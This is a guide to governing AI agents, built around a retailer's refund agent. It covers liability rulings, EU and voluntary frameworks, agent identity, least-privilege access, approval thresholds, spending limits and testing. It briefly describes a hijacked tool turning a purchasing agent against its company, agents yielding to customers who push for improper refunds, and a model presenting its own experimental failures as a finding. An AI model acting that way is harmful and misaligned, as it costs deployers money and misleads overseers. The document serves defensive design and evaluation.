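The Moffatt ruling is a Canadian small-claims decision and does not bind courts elsewhere. Its reasoning seems stronger for an agent, because the company has given the agent tools to act, while the chatbot only gave information. If the refund agent promises a customer $400 against the retailer's policy, the retailer is unlikely to have a good defence in arguing that the agent made the decision. It would have a stronger defence against a customer who had tricked the agent with hidden instructions, since Moffatt won by relying reasonably on the chatbot.

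A later case is testing whether the software's maker can be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accused Workday of discrimination through the screening tools it sells to employers. A federal court in California let the case proceed in July 2024. It accepted that Workday could count as the employers' agent, meaning someone who legally acts on their behalf, if they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, and neither released the employers from their own liability.

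From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product. People can claim compensation from the maker of defective software for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving negligence. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so a customer who is owed a refund cannot use it. How much of those losses a deployer can recover from its supplier depends mainly on their contract. The agent's owner should read the contract's limit on liability before giving the agent a payment tool.

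### What the voluntary frameworks ask for

Laws contain few rules on running an agent day to day. Voluntary frameworks are meant to fill that gap, but they differ in what they cover.

| Framework | What it examines | What it asks of a deployer | What the deployer can show for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agents | Each agent and its use | Limit the risk, name the people responsible, test and monitor, inform users | Its own records; there is no certificate |
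| NIST's concept paper | An agent's identity and access | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | Policies, assigned roles, risk and impact assessments, audits, improvement | A certificate from an outside auditor |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the most useful of the three for someone about to deploy an agent. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA revised the framework in May and June after feedback from more than 60 companies.

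The framework separates how bad a failure would be from how likely it is. The harm depends on the agent's task, its access to sensitive data and outside systems, what it can change, and whether anyone can undo the changes. Failures become more likely with greater autonomy, harder tasks, exposure to untrusted material, and reliance on a supplier's agent that the deployer can't inspect.

In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, turned these factors into a rule. It scored every type of internal IT request on how serious an error would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent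 may not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees for the software it replaced. The case study gives no error rates, and Dayos built the agent on its own product, so the study is better evidence that the method can work than that it is safe.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the narrower problem of how a computer system can identify the agent making a request and determine what it is allowed to do. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper from February and consists partly of questions for industry, including how AI agents differ from other software agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would adapt existing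 login standards such as OAuth and make it possible to trace each action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority. The concept paper sets no requirements, but an owner can already give each agent its own account and record who approved its access.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. An auditor certifies the management system, not a particular agent. The certificate may cover only part of the company, so a buyer should ask for its scope. It is evidence that the company has a process for assessing risks, but not that its refund agent pays the right people. Certification also doesn't give the company the legal presumption of compliance that comes with the EU's harmonised standards.

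Financial companies have less choice, because their regulators can apply existing rules to agents. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, discussed agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. Its concerns include agents that act without a person's approval, exceed their authority, mishandle sensitive data or take many steps that are hard to trace. FINRA suggests that firms monitor agents' access, decide where a person must take part, track actions and restrict what agents can do. The report creates no new duties, but a brokerage that ignored it would struggle to show that its supervision was adequate. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act lets financial institutions meet the Act's monitoring duty by following their existing governance rules.

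### The refund agent and a screening agent compared

Suppose the retailer uses its refund agent with customers in the EU. The agent is not high-risk, so Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 do not apply. But it writes to customers, and since 2 August 2026 providers have had to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, as SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains. The retailer has this duty if it built the agent itself. Consumer law still determines which customers are owed a refund.

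The GDPR also applies, because the agent reads customers' orders and messages. A refused $45 refund probably doesn't affect a customer significantly, but a customer with a statutory right to the money could argue that the refusal has a legal effect. The retailer can avoid most of this dispute by letting any customer ask for a person to reconsider. If customers do so for 2% of the 7,000 requests the agent resolves each month, staff handle 140 more requests, which costs $840 at $6 each.

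A change that the retailer might see as a minor improvement to the queue could make the agent high-risk. The agent passes 3,000 requests a month to staff. If it gives each one to whoever is free, its classification stays the same. If it starts sending the angriest customers to the employees who have handled such customers best, it is allocating tasks based on individual behaviour, which is an Annex III use.

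Suppose the retailer builds a second agent to read job applications, score candidates and reject the weakest. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated job matching and ranking tools as examples of high-risk systems. Moving the work abroad might not avoid the rules, since a US company that assesses candidates based in the EU may be directly subject to them, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

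| Duty | Refund agent | Screening agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Yes | Yes, if it communicates with them |
| Tell people that AI helps decide about them | Not under Article 26 | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Not under the AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Assign trained people to oversee it | Good practice | Yes, from December 2027 |
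| Conformity assessment and registration | No | Yes, because the retailer built it |
| Offer human involvement under the GDPR | Arguable | Yes, already |
| Assess the risks to personal data in advance | Depends on the data and risks | Almost certainly, already |
| Avoid unlawful discrimination | Yes, already | Yes, already, with far more at stake |

Human review is likely to be the most visible cost. If the agent handles 1,000 applications a month and recommends rejecting 800, a recruiter who spends six minutes on each rejection needs 80 hours, which costs $2,400 at $30 an hour. If the agent rejects people on its own and 5% of them ask for a human review, the reviews take four hours and cost $120. However, automatic rejection needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Consent is a weak basis because applicants can hardly refuse, and a company with only 1,000 applications would struggle to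 show that automatic rejection was necessary. The recruiter could instead spend 30 seconds on each rejection, which would cost $200, but this may well be the token review that the authorities do not accept.

### Do rules written for models fit agents?

Critics of the existing rules argue that they suit a product with a fixed purpose, whose maker can assess it before sale and whose user reads its output before acting. Agents often break all of these assumptions. The same agent can answer emails and rank job applicants. Its risks depend heavily on tools that the deployer adds later. Stopping it doesn't recall the emails it has already sent. Even the AI Act's 2026 amendments put "Agentic AI" in a leftover category of emerging technologies, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

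IMDA supports part of this criticism. It warns that agents can act too quickly for people to prevent harm, and that agents working together can behave in ways that could not be predicted by testing each one separately.

The important rules have always covered more than models. The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, and the Act requires more oversight as autonomy increases. Discrimination and consumer law apply to the outcome, whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent produced it. IMDA considers most of the risks familiar and holds that principles such as accountability and fairness still apply, though organisations need to translate them into practice for agents.

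The reply is convincing on who is responsible, and *Moffatt* suggests that courts can decide this without a new legal theory. The critics have a better case on procedure. An assessment before release is of little use for an agent that gains three new tools the following month, and a general office assistant has no single purpose to assess. If a manager asks such an assistant to rank 50 CVs, the company may have begun a high-risk use without its legal department knowing. Until regulators give clearer guidance, an owner can write down what each agent is for, block the high-risk uses it was not assessed for, and repeat the six questions before anyone gives it a new tool.

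## Listing agents and limiting what each may do

A company can limit only the agents it knows about, so it first finds its agents and records what each one is for. It then gives each agent its own identity, grants it only the access its task needs, and decides which actions need a person's approval. Each step relies on the one before. For example, nobody can withdraw an agent's access without knowing which account it uses.

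### Finding the agents and recording them

Many companies have agents that their IT department did not set up, as the surveys of unknown agents suggest. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call these shadow agents. They may run on access that an employee granted, on keys that several people share, or on passwords stored on someone's own computer. That suggests where to look:

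1. List every outside application that staff have allowed into their email, files or calendars.
2. List the access keys that the company's systems have issued to programs, and find out who uses each one.
3. Search invoices and expense claims for AI models and automation software.
4. Ask every team what it runs, and promise that nobody will get into trouble for answering.

The promise matters because staff often know they are breaking a rule. A research firm surveyed 492 office workers and 292 executives in March 2026 for *AI Agents at Work 2026*, a report by Okta, which sells software for managing logins. In the survey, 52% of the workers said they had used an AI tool without approval, while 90% of the executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their organisation used. The question covered chatbots as well as agents, so the 52% overstates the share of workers running unapproved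 agents.

When explaining why they used their own account, 80% of the workers said it was easier, and 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. Only 6% did not know they needed approval. Reminding people of the rule would therefore do little, but a faster process might help. The retailer could give same-day approval to agents that only read public information, and keep the full review for agents that make payments, or send or delete things.

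Each agent then needs a record. The one for the refund agent might look like this:

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide refund requests that customers send by email, and pay valid ones |
| Not for | Fraud investigations, complaints about staff, assigning work |
| Owner | The head of customer service, with a named deputy |
| Data | The customer's account, orders and deliveries; the refund policy |
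| Tools | Read email, look up records, pay a refund, write to the customer, close a ticket |
| Model and instructions | The version of each, with the date of the last change |
| Identity | An account that no person or other agent uses |
| Limits | Refunds up to $100 alone; a daily total |
| End date | Twelve months from launch, unless the owner renews it |

The owner should be a person rather than a department, so that someone can be reached at night. *AI Identity* (2026) cites a group that specialises in accounts for software, which similarly advises companies to record an owner for every identity they issue.

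Most companies have no formal process for retiring agents. With an end date, an agent shuts down unless someone decides to keep it running. Surapani and colleagues suggest four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. A retired agent loses its access but stays on the list, so the company can still explain a payment the agent made a year earlier.

The record also goes out of date when the agent changes. If an agent with permission to read calendars gains access to email, it can do far more than its owner approved, even though its code is the same. The same can happen when a supplier changes what a tool does. Surapani and colleagues would require a new approval in both cases.

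Security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommend regularly comparing the list with the agents actually running to keep it accurate. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also tells companies to refuse access to any agent or key that is not on the list. This gives staff a strong reason to register their agents. But refusing access from the first day could break useful processes that rely on unlisted agents or keys, so it would be wise to spend a few weeks only recording what the rule would have blocked.

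### Why an agent should not borrow an employee's login

Suppose the refund agent uses the login of Dana, a supervisor who may refund up to $1,000 and change customers' bank details. This is quick to set up but causes three problems.

The retailer can't limit the agent separately because its systems can't distinguish the agent from Dana. The agent may therefore do anything Dana may do. Lowering the account's refund limit to $100 would stop Dana from working.

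The retailer also can't trace what the agent did. The payment system records that Dana paid a refund at 3:12 a.m., and Dana may not know why. If Dana did steal from the company, Dana could blame the agent.

Shutting off the agent is just as awkward, because changing the password also locks Dana out. When Dana leaves, the IT department must either close the account, which stops refunds without warning, or keep a former employee's login active.

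*Overlaying Governance* (2026) therefore treats it as a basic requirement that agents have their own identity and do not impersonate users. The agents act on permissions that someone has delegated to them.

A common alternative is a service account, a login for a program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that these accounts tend to have long-lived passwords that developers write into configuration files, and permanent permissions that nobody reviews. An agent makes this worse because it chooses its actions based on material the developer never saw, and it can pass work to other agents. If five agents share one service account, the retailer has the same trouble tracing and stopping them as it had with Dana's login.

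One advantage of a borrowed login is that the agent can't open anything its user couldn't. An agent that answers questions for a junior employee should not see the directors' salaries. Delegated access keeps this limit without having the agent impersonate the user.

### Short-lived credentials and delegated access

A credential is whatever a program presents to get into a system, such as a password, a key or a token (a small digital pass). Suppose an employee asks the refund agent to look into a disputed order. With short-lived credentials and delegated access, the steps are as follows:

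1. The agent's program starts, and an identity service checks that it is the registered program running in the right place. The service issues proof of identity that lasts a few minutes and renews automatically. SPIFFE is an open standard for this.
2. The employee signs in and receives a token that proves who they are.
3. The agent sends both proofs to an authorisation server and asks to read one order. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app" screens, has an extension for such requests called token exchange.
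4. The server checks what the employee may do and what the agent may do. It issues a token that names both, allows only what both may do, works only for the order system, and expires after ten minutes.
5. The order system checks the token, returns the order and records both names.
6. The token expires. If the agent needs more, it must ask again, and the server will refuse if the owner has suspended the agent or the employee has lost access.

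Most of the refund agent's work starts with a customer's email, so no employee has signed in and the second step is missing. The agent then acts on the retailer's own authority, and only the limits on its account restrict what it can do. Those limits need to be tighter than for an agent that always works for a signed-in employee.

Agents can also continue working after the employee has signed out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations to have a clear policy on whether the credentials then expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh authorisation. It also recommends that deployers recheck an agent's credentials when its model changes.

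Even a token with a short lifetime can allow large payment losses. A thief who could pay out $100 every second with a ten-minute token would take $60,000 before it expired. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a stricter design for such actions. The system checks the proposed transaction against the limits, sets the amount aside, and only then issues a credential that works once.

Another option is to keep credentials away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys designs, including some in which an intermediary holds the payment key and carries out the operation for the agent. An attacker who controls the agent can still request payments but can't steal the key and use it elsewhere.

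Common standards only partly cover limits on what agents may do. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary OAuth permission to send email doesn't specify who may receive it or for what purpose. NIST is still working on the subject. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and a demonstration project is planned. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments but doesn't yet offer a practical guide. Until it does, companies will have to combine existing tools.

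### Granting the least access

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. One of NIST's open questions is how to apply the rule when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

Giving an agent every permission that might be useful is tempting but risky. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems to reduce friction, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can now use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal.

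Removing unneeded tools is only part of the answer. Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels, which would work like this for the refund agent:

| Level | Limit on the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Which tools it has | No tool for changing bank details, prices or orders |
| When it may use them | It can pay only after looking up the order and the policy |
| What it may enter | No more than the customer paid, and only to the original payment method |
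| What it gets back | The last four digits of a card, never the whole number |
| What it may pass on | It can't create other agents or lend them its access |

The third level is easy to miss. Banning an agent from changing the bank details on file won't stop it from sending money to a stranger unless the payment tool also restricts which account numbers it accepts.

An agent can often reach the same goal in several ways that need different access. To confirm that a kettle arrived, for example, it could check the courier's delivery status or read the customer's entire message history. The owner should grant access to the delivery status and see whether the agent manages without the message history. The owner can also run the agent on old requests with payments switched off, note which tools and records it needs, and grant only those.

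These limits have to be enforced outside the model. Telling an agent never to refund more than $100 will usually work, but Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's training and instructions only make forbidden actions less likely. They also describe a trade-off in where to put the check. A check near the model has more information about the task, but the agent may be able to reach the tool by another route. A check inside the payment system is much harder to bypass, but it may receive only the amount and the account.

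The retailer can use both. The payment system enforces the $100 limit and allows refunds only to the original payment method, while the program that runs the agent's tools checks that the refund matches the order in the customer's email.

### Which actions need approval

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval.

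Likelihood is hard to estimate for a new agent, and an attacker can change it overnight. How quickly someone would notice an error is easier to find out, and it determines how far the losses build up:

*total loss = wrong actions per day × days until someone notices × loss per action × share the company can't recover*

If the refund agent wrongly pays 20 refunds a day at $45 each and the retailer recovers a fifth of the money, the loss is $3,600 if nobody notices for five days and $720 if someone notices after one day.

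A simple scheme is to count how many of three risks apply to each action: an error could cost more than $100, be hard to undo, or go unnoticed for more than a day. If none applies, the agent may act freely. If one applies, it may act alone but within limits. If two apply, it must ask a person first, and if all three apply, it should not have the tool at all.

| Action | Over $100? | Hard to undo? | Unnoticed for over a day? | Rule |
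|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's orders | No | No | No | Freely |
| Refund up to $100 | No | Yes | No | Alone, within a daily limit |
| Write to the customer | No | Yes | No | Alone, once the payment has gone through |
| Refund more than $100 | Yes | Yes | No | Ask a person |
| Change bank details | Yes | Yes | Yes | Never |

Some of these answers depend on other controls. Reading orders is harmless only if the tool can open only the orders of the customer who wrote, and if an unusual number of lookups raises an alarm. The retailer will notice a wrong refund within a day only if someone compares the day's refunds with the returns. Changing bank details is the worst action on the list because a fraudster could receive every later payment, and the customer may notice only when an expected payment doesn't arrive.

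The scheme is crude and needs one exception. Any action that could cause a loss the company can't bear should require approval, even if the action is easy to notice and undo. For example, deleting the order database should require approval no matter how good the backups are.

A company can calculate the $100 threshold. A staff review costs $1. Suppose 2% of the agent's proposed refunds are wrong and reviewers catch half of those. A review then saves 1% of the refund on average, so it pays for itself only when the refund is more than $100. If the error rate were 1%, the threshold would be $200.

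The agent resolves 7,000 requests each month. If a tenth of them involve refunds of more than $100, staff review those 700 at a cost of $700, compared with $7,000 to review all the requests.

An approval should cover one specific action and expire soon. Suppose a manager approves a $240 refund at 9 a.m., a colleague pays the customer by hand at 10, and the agent pays again at 11. Zhou and Zhang describe how an authorisation that was sound when given can go out of date while an agent is still working. The payment system should therefore check the order again just before it pays. The reviewer also needs to see the amount, the order, the destination and the agent's reasons, because they can't judge a bare "Allow this action?" prompt.

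### Many small refunds

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total, because an agent can make many payments that are each within its authority. A customer who wants $900 back for a television could ask for $100 nine times, and a thief with hundreds of accounts could ask for $90 from each.

Applying the $100 limit to the total refunded on each order, and to each customer's total over 30 days, prevents the problem with the television. The retailer also needs a daily limit on the agent's total payments, because the thief with hundreds of accounts can stay within the other limits on each one.

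The agent resolves about 210 requests a day, or 6,300 a month, that involve $100 or less. If it pays all of them and the average is $45, it pays out about $9,450 on a normal day. A daily limit of $14,000 leaves room for payouts almost 50% higher than that. The limit would also reduce the most an attacker could take in an eight-hour night, at $100 every ten seconds, from $288,000 to $14,000.

If requests double after Christmas, about 109 refunds a day will exceed the limit. Staff can approve these at a cost of $1 each, so the retailer pays only about $109 a day, though some customers wait longer.

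The details of the limit matter:

- **It should cover the last 24 hours.** If it resets at midnight, an attacker can use up two days' allowance in a few minutes and take $28,000.
- **The system should set money aside before it pays.** Otherwise two copies of the agent could each find that $100 is left, and both could pay it. *Provable Authority* sets aside the amount in a single step for this reason.
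- **Each refund needs its own reference number.** If a payment times out, the agent may not know whether it went through and may try again. The payment system can then recognise the second attempt and ignore it.

Information also adds up, and this is harder to control. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can combine calendar, location, email and contact data to work out relationships that no single source reveals. Spending is easy to total in dollars, but nobody has an equally good way to measure how much an agent has learned. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on this kind of accumulation one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

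### What companies do in practice

The most detailed evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had systems in production or a pilot. Among those systems, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, including 47% that ran fewer than five.

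In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had planned. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, in a sealed test environment. Other teams used limits similar to those above. One agent could only read the live systems and write bug reports for engineers. Another had the same permissions as the person using it.

The 68% figure is uncertain because only 60 people answered that question. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and this sample was not random. Pan and colleagues found respondents largely through their own networks and events, and they advise against treating the figures as fixed measures of how common each practice is. Several of the companies that funded the research, including Google, Amazon and IBM, sell AI. The teams were also using models such as OpenAI's o3 and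 Claude Opus 4.1, which much stronger models have since replaced.

The number of steps an agent takes is also a poor measure of its risk. With eight tool calls per request, the refund agent would fall within the 68% even if it could pay any amount to anyone.

Anthropic's February 2026 study, the source of the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions, examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents instead of asking the agents' builders. Of these calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

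These figures probably overstate human control. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat the figure for involvement as an upper bound. Involvement also implies much less control than approval does. However, the figures may miss reviews that a customer's staff did later, where Anthropic couldn't observe them.

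The study covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. It counts individual calls, so an agent that makes 500 small edits to a program has far more weight in the results than one that makes a single payment. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests, so the 0.8% is an uncertain guide to agents in real use, even in programming.

Newer figures come mainly from surveys of managers. In Okta's survey, 34% of executives said they always applied the same security controls to agents and other automated systems as to people. By December, EY found that a fifth of organisations let agents start financial transactions. Agents also have more tools available. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public tools for agents created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. These figures suggest that agents have gained authority since Pan and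 colleagues did their interviews, but none of them updates the figure for how many steps agents take alone.

### How much freedom to give an agent

Anthropic argues that agents can handle more freedom than companies give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". The evidence comes mostly from Claude Code, its programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that users were partly catching up with what the models could already do. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while people stepped in 3.3 times per session, down from 5.4.

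New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people can keep control by watching and stepping in, and that requiring approval of every action would slow work without necessarily making it safer.

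The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are much stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Each side has an obvious bias. Anthropic earns more when agents do more, and security agencies get blamed for breaches but get no credit for saved working hours. The evidence for the overhang is good, but it mainly concerns programming, where people can test the result before they use it, whereas a wrong refund produces no error message. Success on honest tasks is also weak evidence that an agent will resist attempts to trick it.

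The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Anthropic objects to mandatory approvals but supports restricting an agent's access. A company can tightly limit an agent's access and spending while requiring few approvals. This seems clearly right for the refund agent. The payment restrictions and the daily limit cost little and hold even if the agent is fooled, whereas approving every refund is expensive and would probably make reviewers bored and careless.

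The retailer can then use its own review results to decide whether to raise the $100 limit. Suppose staff review 300 refunds of between $100 and $150 in a month, averaging $125. If they stop six wrong ones, the reviews save $750 and cost $300, so the limit should stay. If they stop only one, the reviews save $125, and the limit could rise to $150 if the next few months are similar. Before raising it, the owner should add some deliberately wrong refunds to the queue, because staff would also stop very few wrong refunds if they were approving everything.

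## Testing an agent before release

Limits on access and spending cap the damage from the refund agent's mistakes, but they don't show how often it makes them. The retailer can find out in five stages:

1. Build test cases from requests that staff have already handled.
2. Run the agent on the cases, and run the hardest ones several times.
3. Read the traces, including those of cases the agent got right.
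4. Run the agent alongside staff on new requests, without letting it pay or write to anyone.
5. Let it handle a small share of requests alone.

The retailer should try to find as many mistakes as possible in the first four stages, when they waste only staff time, because a mistake in the last stage reaches a customer.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Benchmark scores can help an owner shortlist models, but they are a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job.

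Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Epoch had run an earlier round in October with 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models at that time met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing.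 It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Before letting a model handle refunds, an owner can copy Epoch's method of testing models on the actual job and grading them by the same standard as staff. The owner can't tell from eleven research and design tasks whether a model is fit for refund work. Most refund requests are clearly defined, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on that kind of work.

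Even a customer service benchmark may be unreliable, because its tasks can contain errors. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the airline part of τ-bench, the simulated service desk. They took the results of 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 tasks and looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two AI models then read the records of failed runs to judge whether the agent or the task was at fault, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

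Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of these, a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

The researchers scored each agent by the share of tasks it got right on all five tries. The agents averaged 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% without the flawed tasks. They therefore averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed half, so those tasks provided almost no information about the agents.

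The finding seems solid because a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the same 25. However, the AI judges considered only failed runs, so they could find errors that lowered scores but not errors that raised them. The corrected 40.0% may therefore be too high.

### Building test cases from past work

Suppose the retailer draws 570 past requests at random. If the agent passes 30% of them to staff, about 400 decisions remain to check. Each test case needs the customer's email, the records the agent can look up, the correct decision and a list of things the agent must not do.

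The records have to be as they were when the email arrived. If the order already shows a refund, the agent can read the answer there. Kirgis and colleagues describe programming agents that similarly found a later version of the code they were supposed to repair. Dates need the same care, since some of the flawed airline tasks involved cancelling reservations whose dates had already passed.

The original decision isn't always correct, so a second employee should make a decision on each request without seeing the first one, and a supervisor should settle any differences. At 12 minutes per request, this costs $3,420, plus the supervisor's time. It also gives the retailer an error rate for its staff, which it needs because the agent only has to be compared with them, not with perfection. If two good employees often disagree about the same kind of request, the refund policy is probably unclear,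 and the retailer should fix it before attributing errors to the agent.

A program can check whether the agent paid the right amount, but judging an email to a customer is harder. The Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on freelance projects, uses human evaluators. They compare the AI's work with a paid professional's finished work and decide whether it is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The retailer could compare the agent's emails with those its staff sent.

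A random sample will contain few difficult requests, so the retailer should add perhaps 50 more. It should score these separately, because including them would distort the estimate of how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, give some good examples. They tested models on 150 customer support tasks at a simulated online retailer of computer parts, built by their employer, Surge AI. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks in December 2025. Much stronger models have since appeared, but the kinds of failure are still worth testing:

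- Several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs". They found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards.
- A customer wanted a refund because a child had used the customer's card without permission, and mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 failed to recognise this as a return.
- A customer gave the name on the account so that the shop could find it. GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name.

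For the refund agent, hard cases might include misspelled names, two orders for the same kettle, and requests the policy doesn't mention. The tests should also cover attacks.

### Running the cases and counting failures

Small error rates add up over a task. If each of the refund agent's eight steps is right 99% of the time, all eight will be right about 92% of the time (0.99⁸). Getting 99% of requests right would require each step to be right about 99.87% of the time. Both figures assume that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. In practice, looking up the wrong order will spoil most of the later steps, while an agent that notices a mistake may recover from it.

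A model may also handle the same request differently on different tries. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every try, and the tries are independent, it gets the same task right eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also succeeds on 90% of tries, but it gets 90% of the tasks right eight times in a row.

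Those two agents have the same average but need different treatment. If all the failures are on the same kind of request, such as orders paid partly with a gift card, the retailer can send those requests to staff. If the failures are scattered at random, the retailer can't know in advance which requests to send. Running each hard case eight times helps the retailer tell which pattern an agent has.

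An agent that passes every test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. At that rate, the refund agent would make about 70 wrong decisions among the 7,000 requests it resolves each month.

For the results to be independent, the retailer needs 300 separate requests that are typical of the real ones. Running 60 requests five times each also produces 300 results, but if the agent does the same thing every time, the retailer has tested only 60 requests, and the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is almost 5%. To estimate how often the agent fails, the retailer should therefore spend its money on more requests rather than more repeats.

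### Reading the traces

An agent can reach the right answer by luck. If the refund agent pays the correct $45 without looking up the order, it will still pass a test that checks only the payment. Someone should read the traces to see whether the agent opened the right customer's records, checked the policy before deciding and told the customer only what had happened.

Overall scores can also hide how an agent fails. Kirgis and colleagues selected 13 valid airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushed for an exception to the policy. They used an AI judge to count how often each agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, so the comparison doesn't help in choosing a model today.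 But it shows why a retailer whose customers argue should test separately how often an agent gives in.

A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show the size of an error. The researchers cite earlier tests in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, which such a score treats the same as an error of one cent.

Reading 400 traces at three minutes each takes 20 hours and costs $600. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of production agents depended mainly on human evaluation. An AI judge can reduce the amount people have to read, but it also makes mistakes. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 flawed airline tasks but also wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine.

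Such a judge is useful as a first filter if people check what it flags and a sample of what it doesn't. Newer models may do better, and the retailer can measure this by first having an employee label 50 traces to compare with the judge's labels. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using traces that weren't used to write the judge's instructions, because otherwise the judge will look more accurate than it is.

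### Running the agent alongside staff

Testing on past requests can't show how the agent handles this month's products or a courier's new tracking page. So in the fourth stage, the agent receives each new request at the same time as the staff and decides what it would do. Its payment and email tools record each attempted action but don't carry it out. Staff handle the request as usual, so customers notice nothing.

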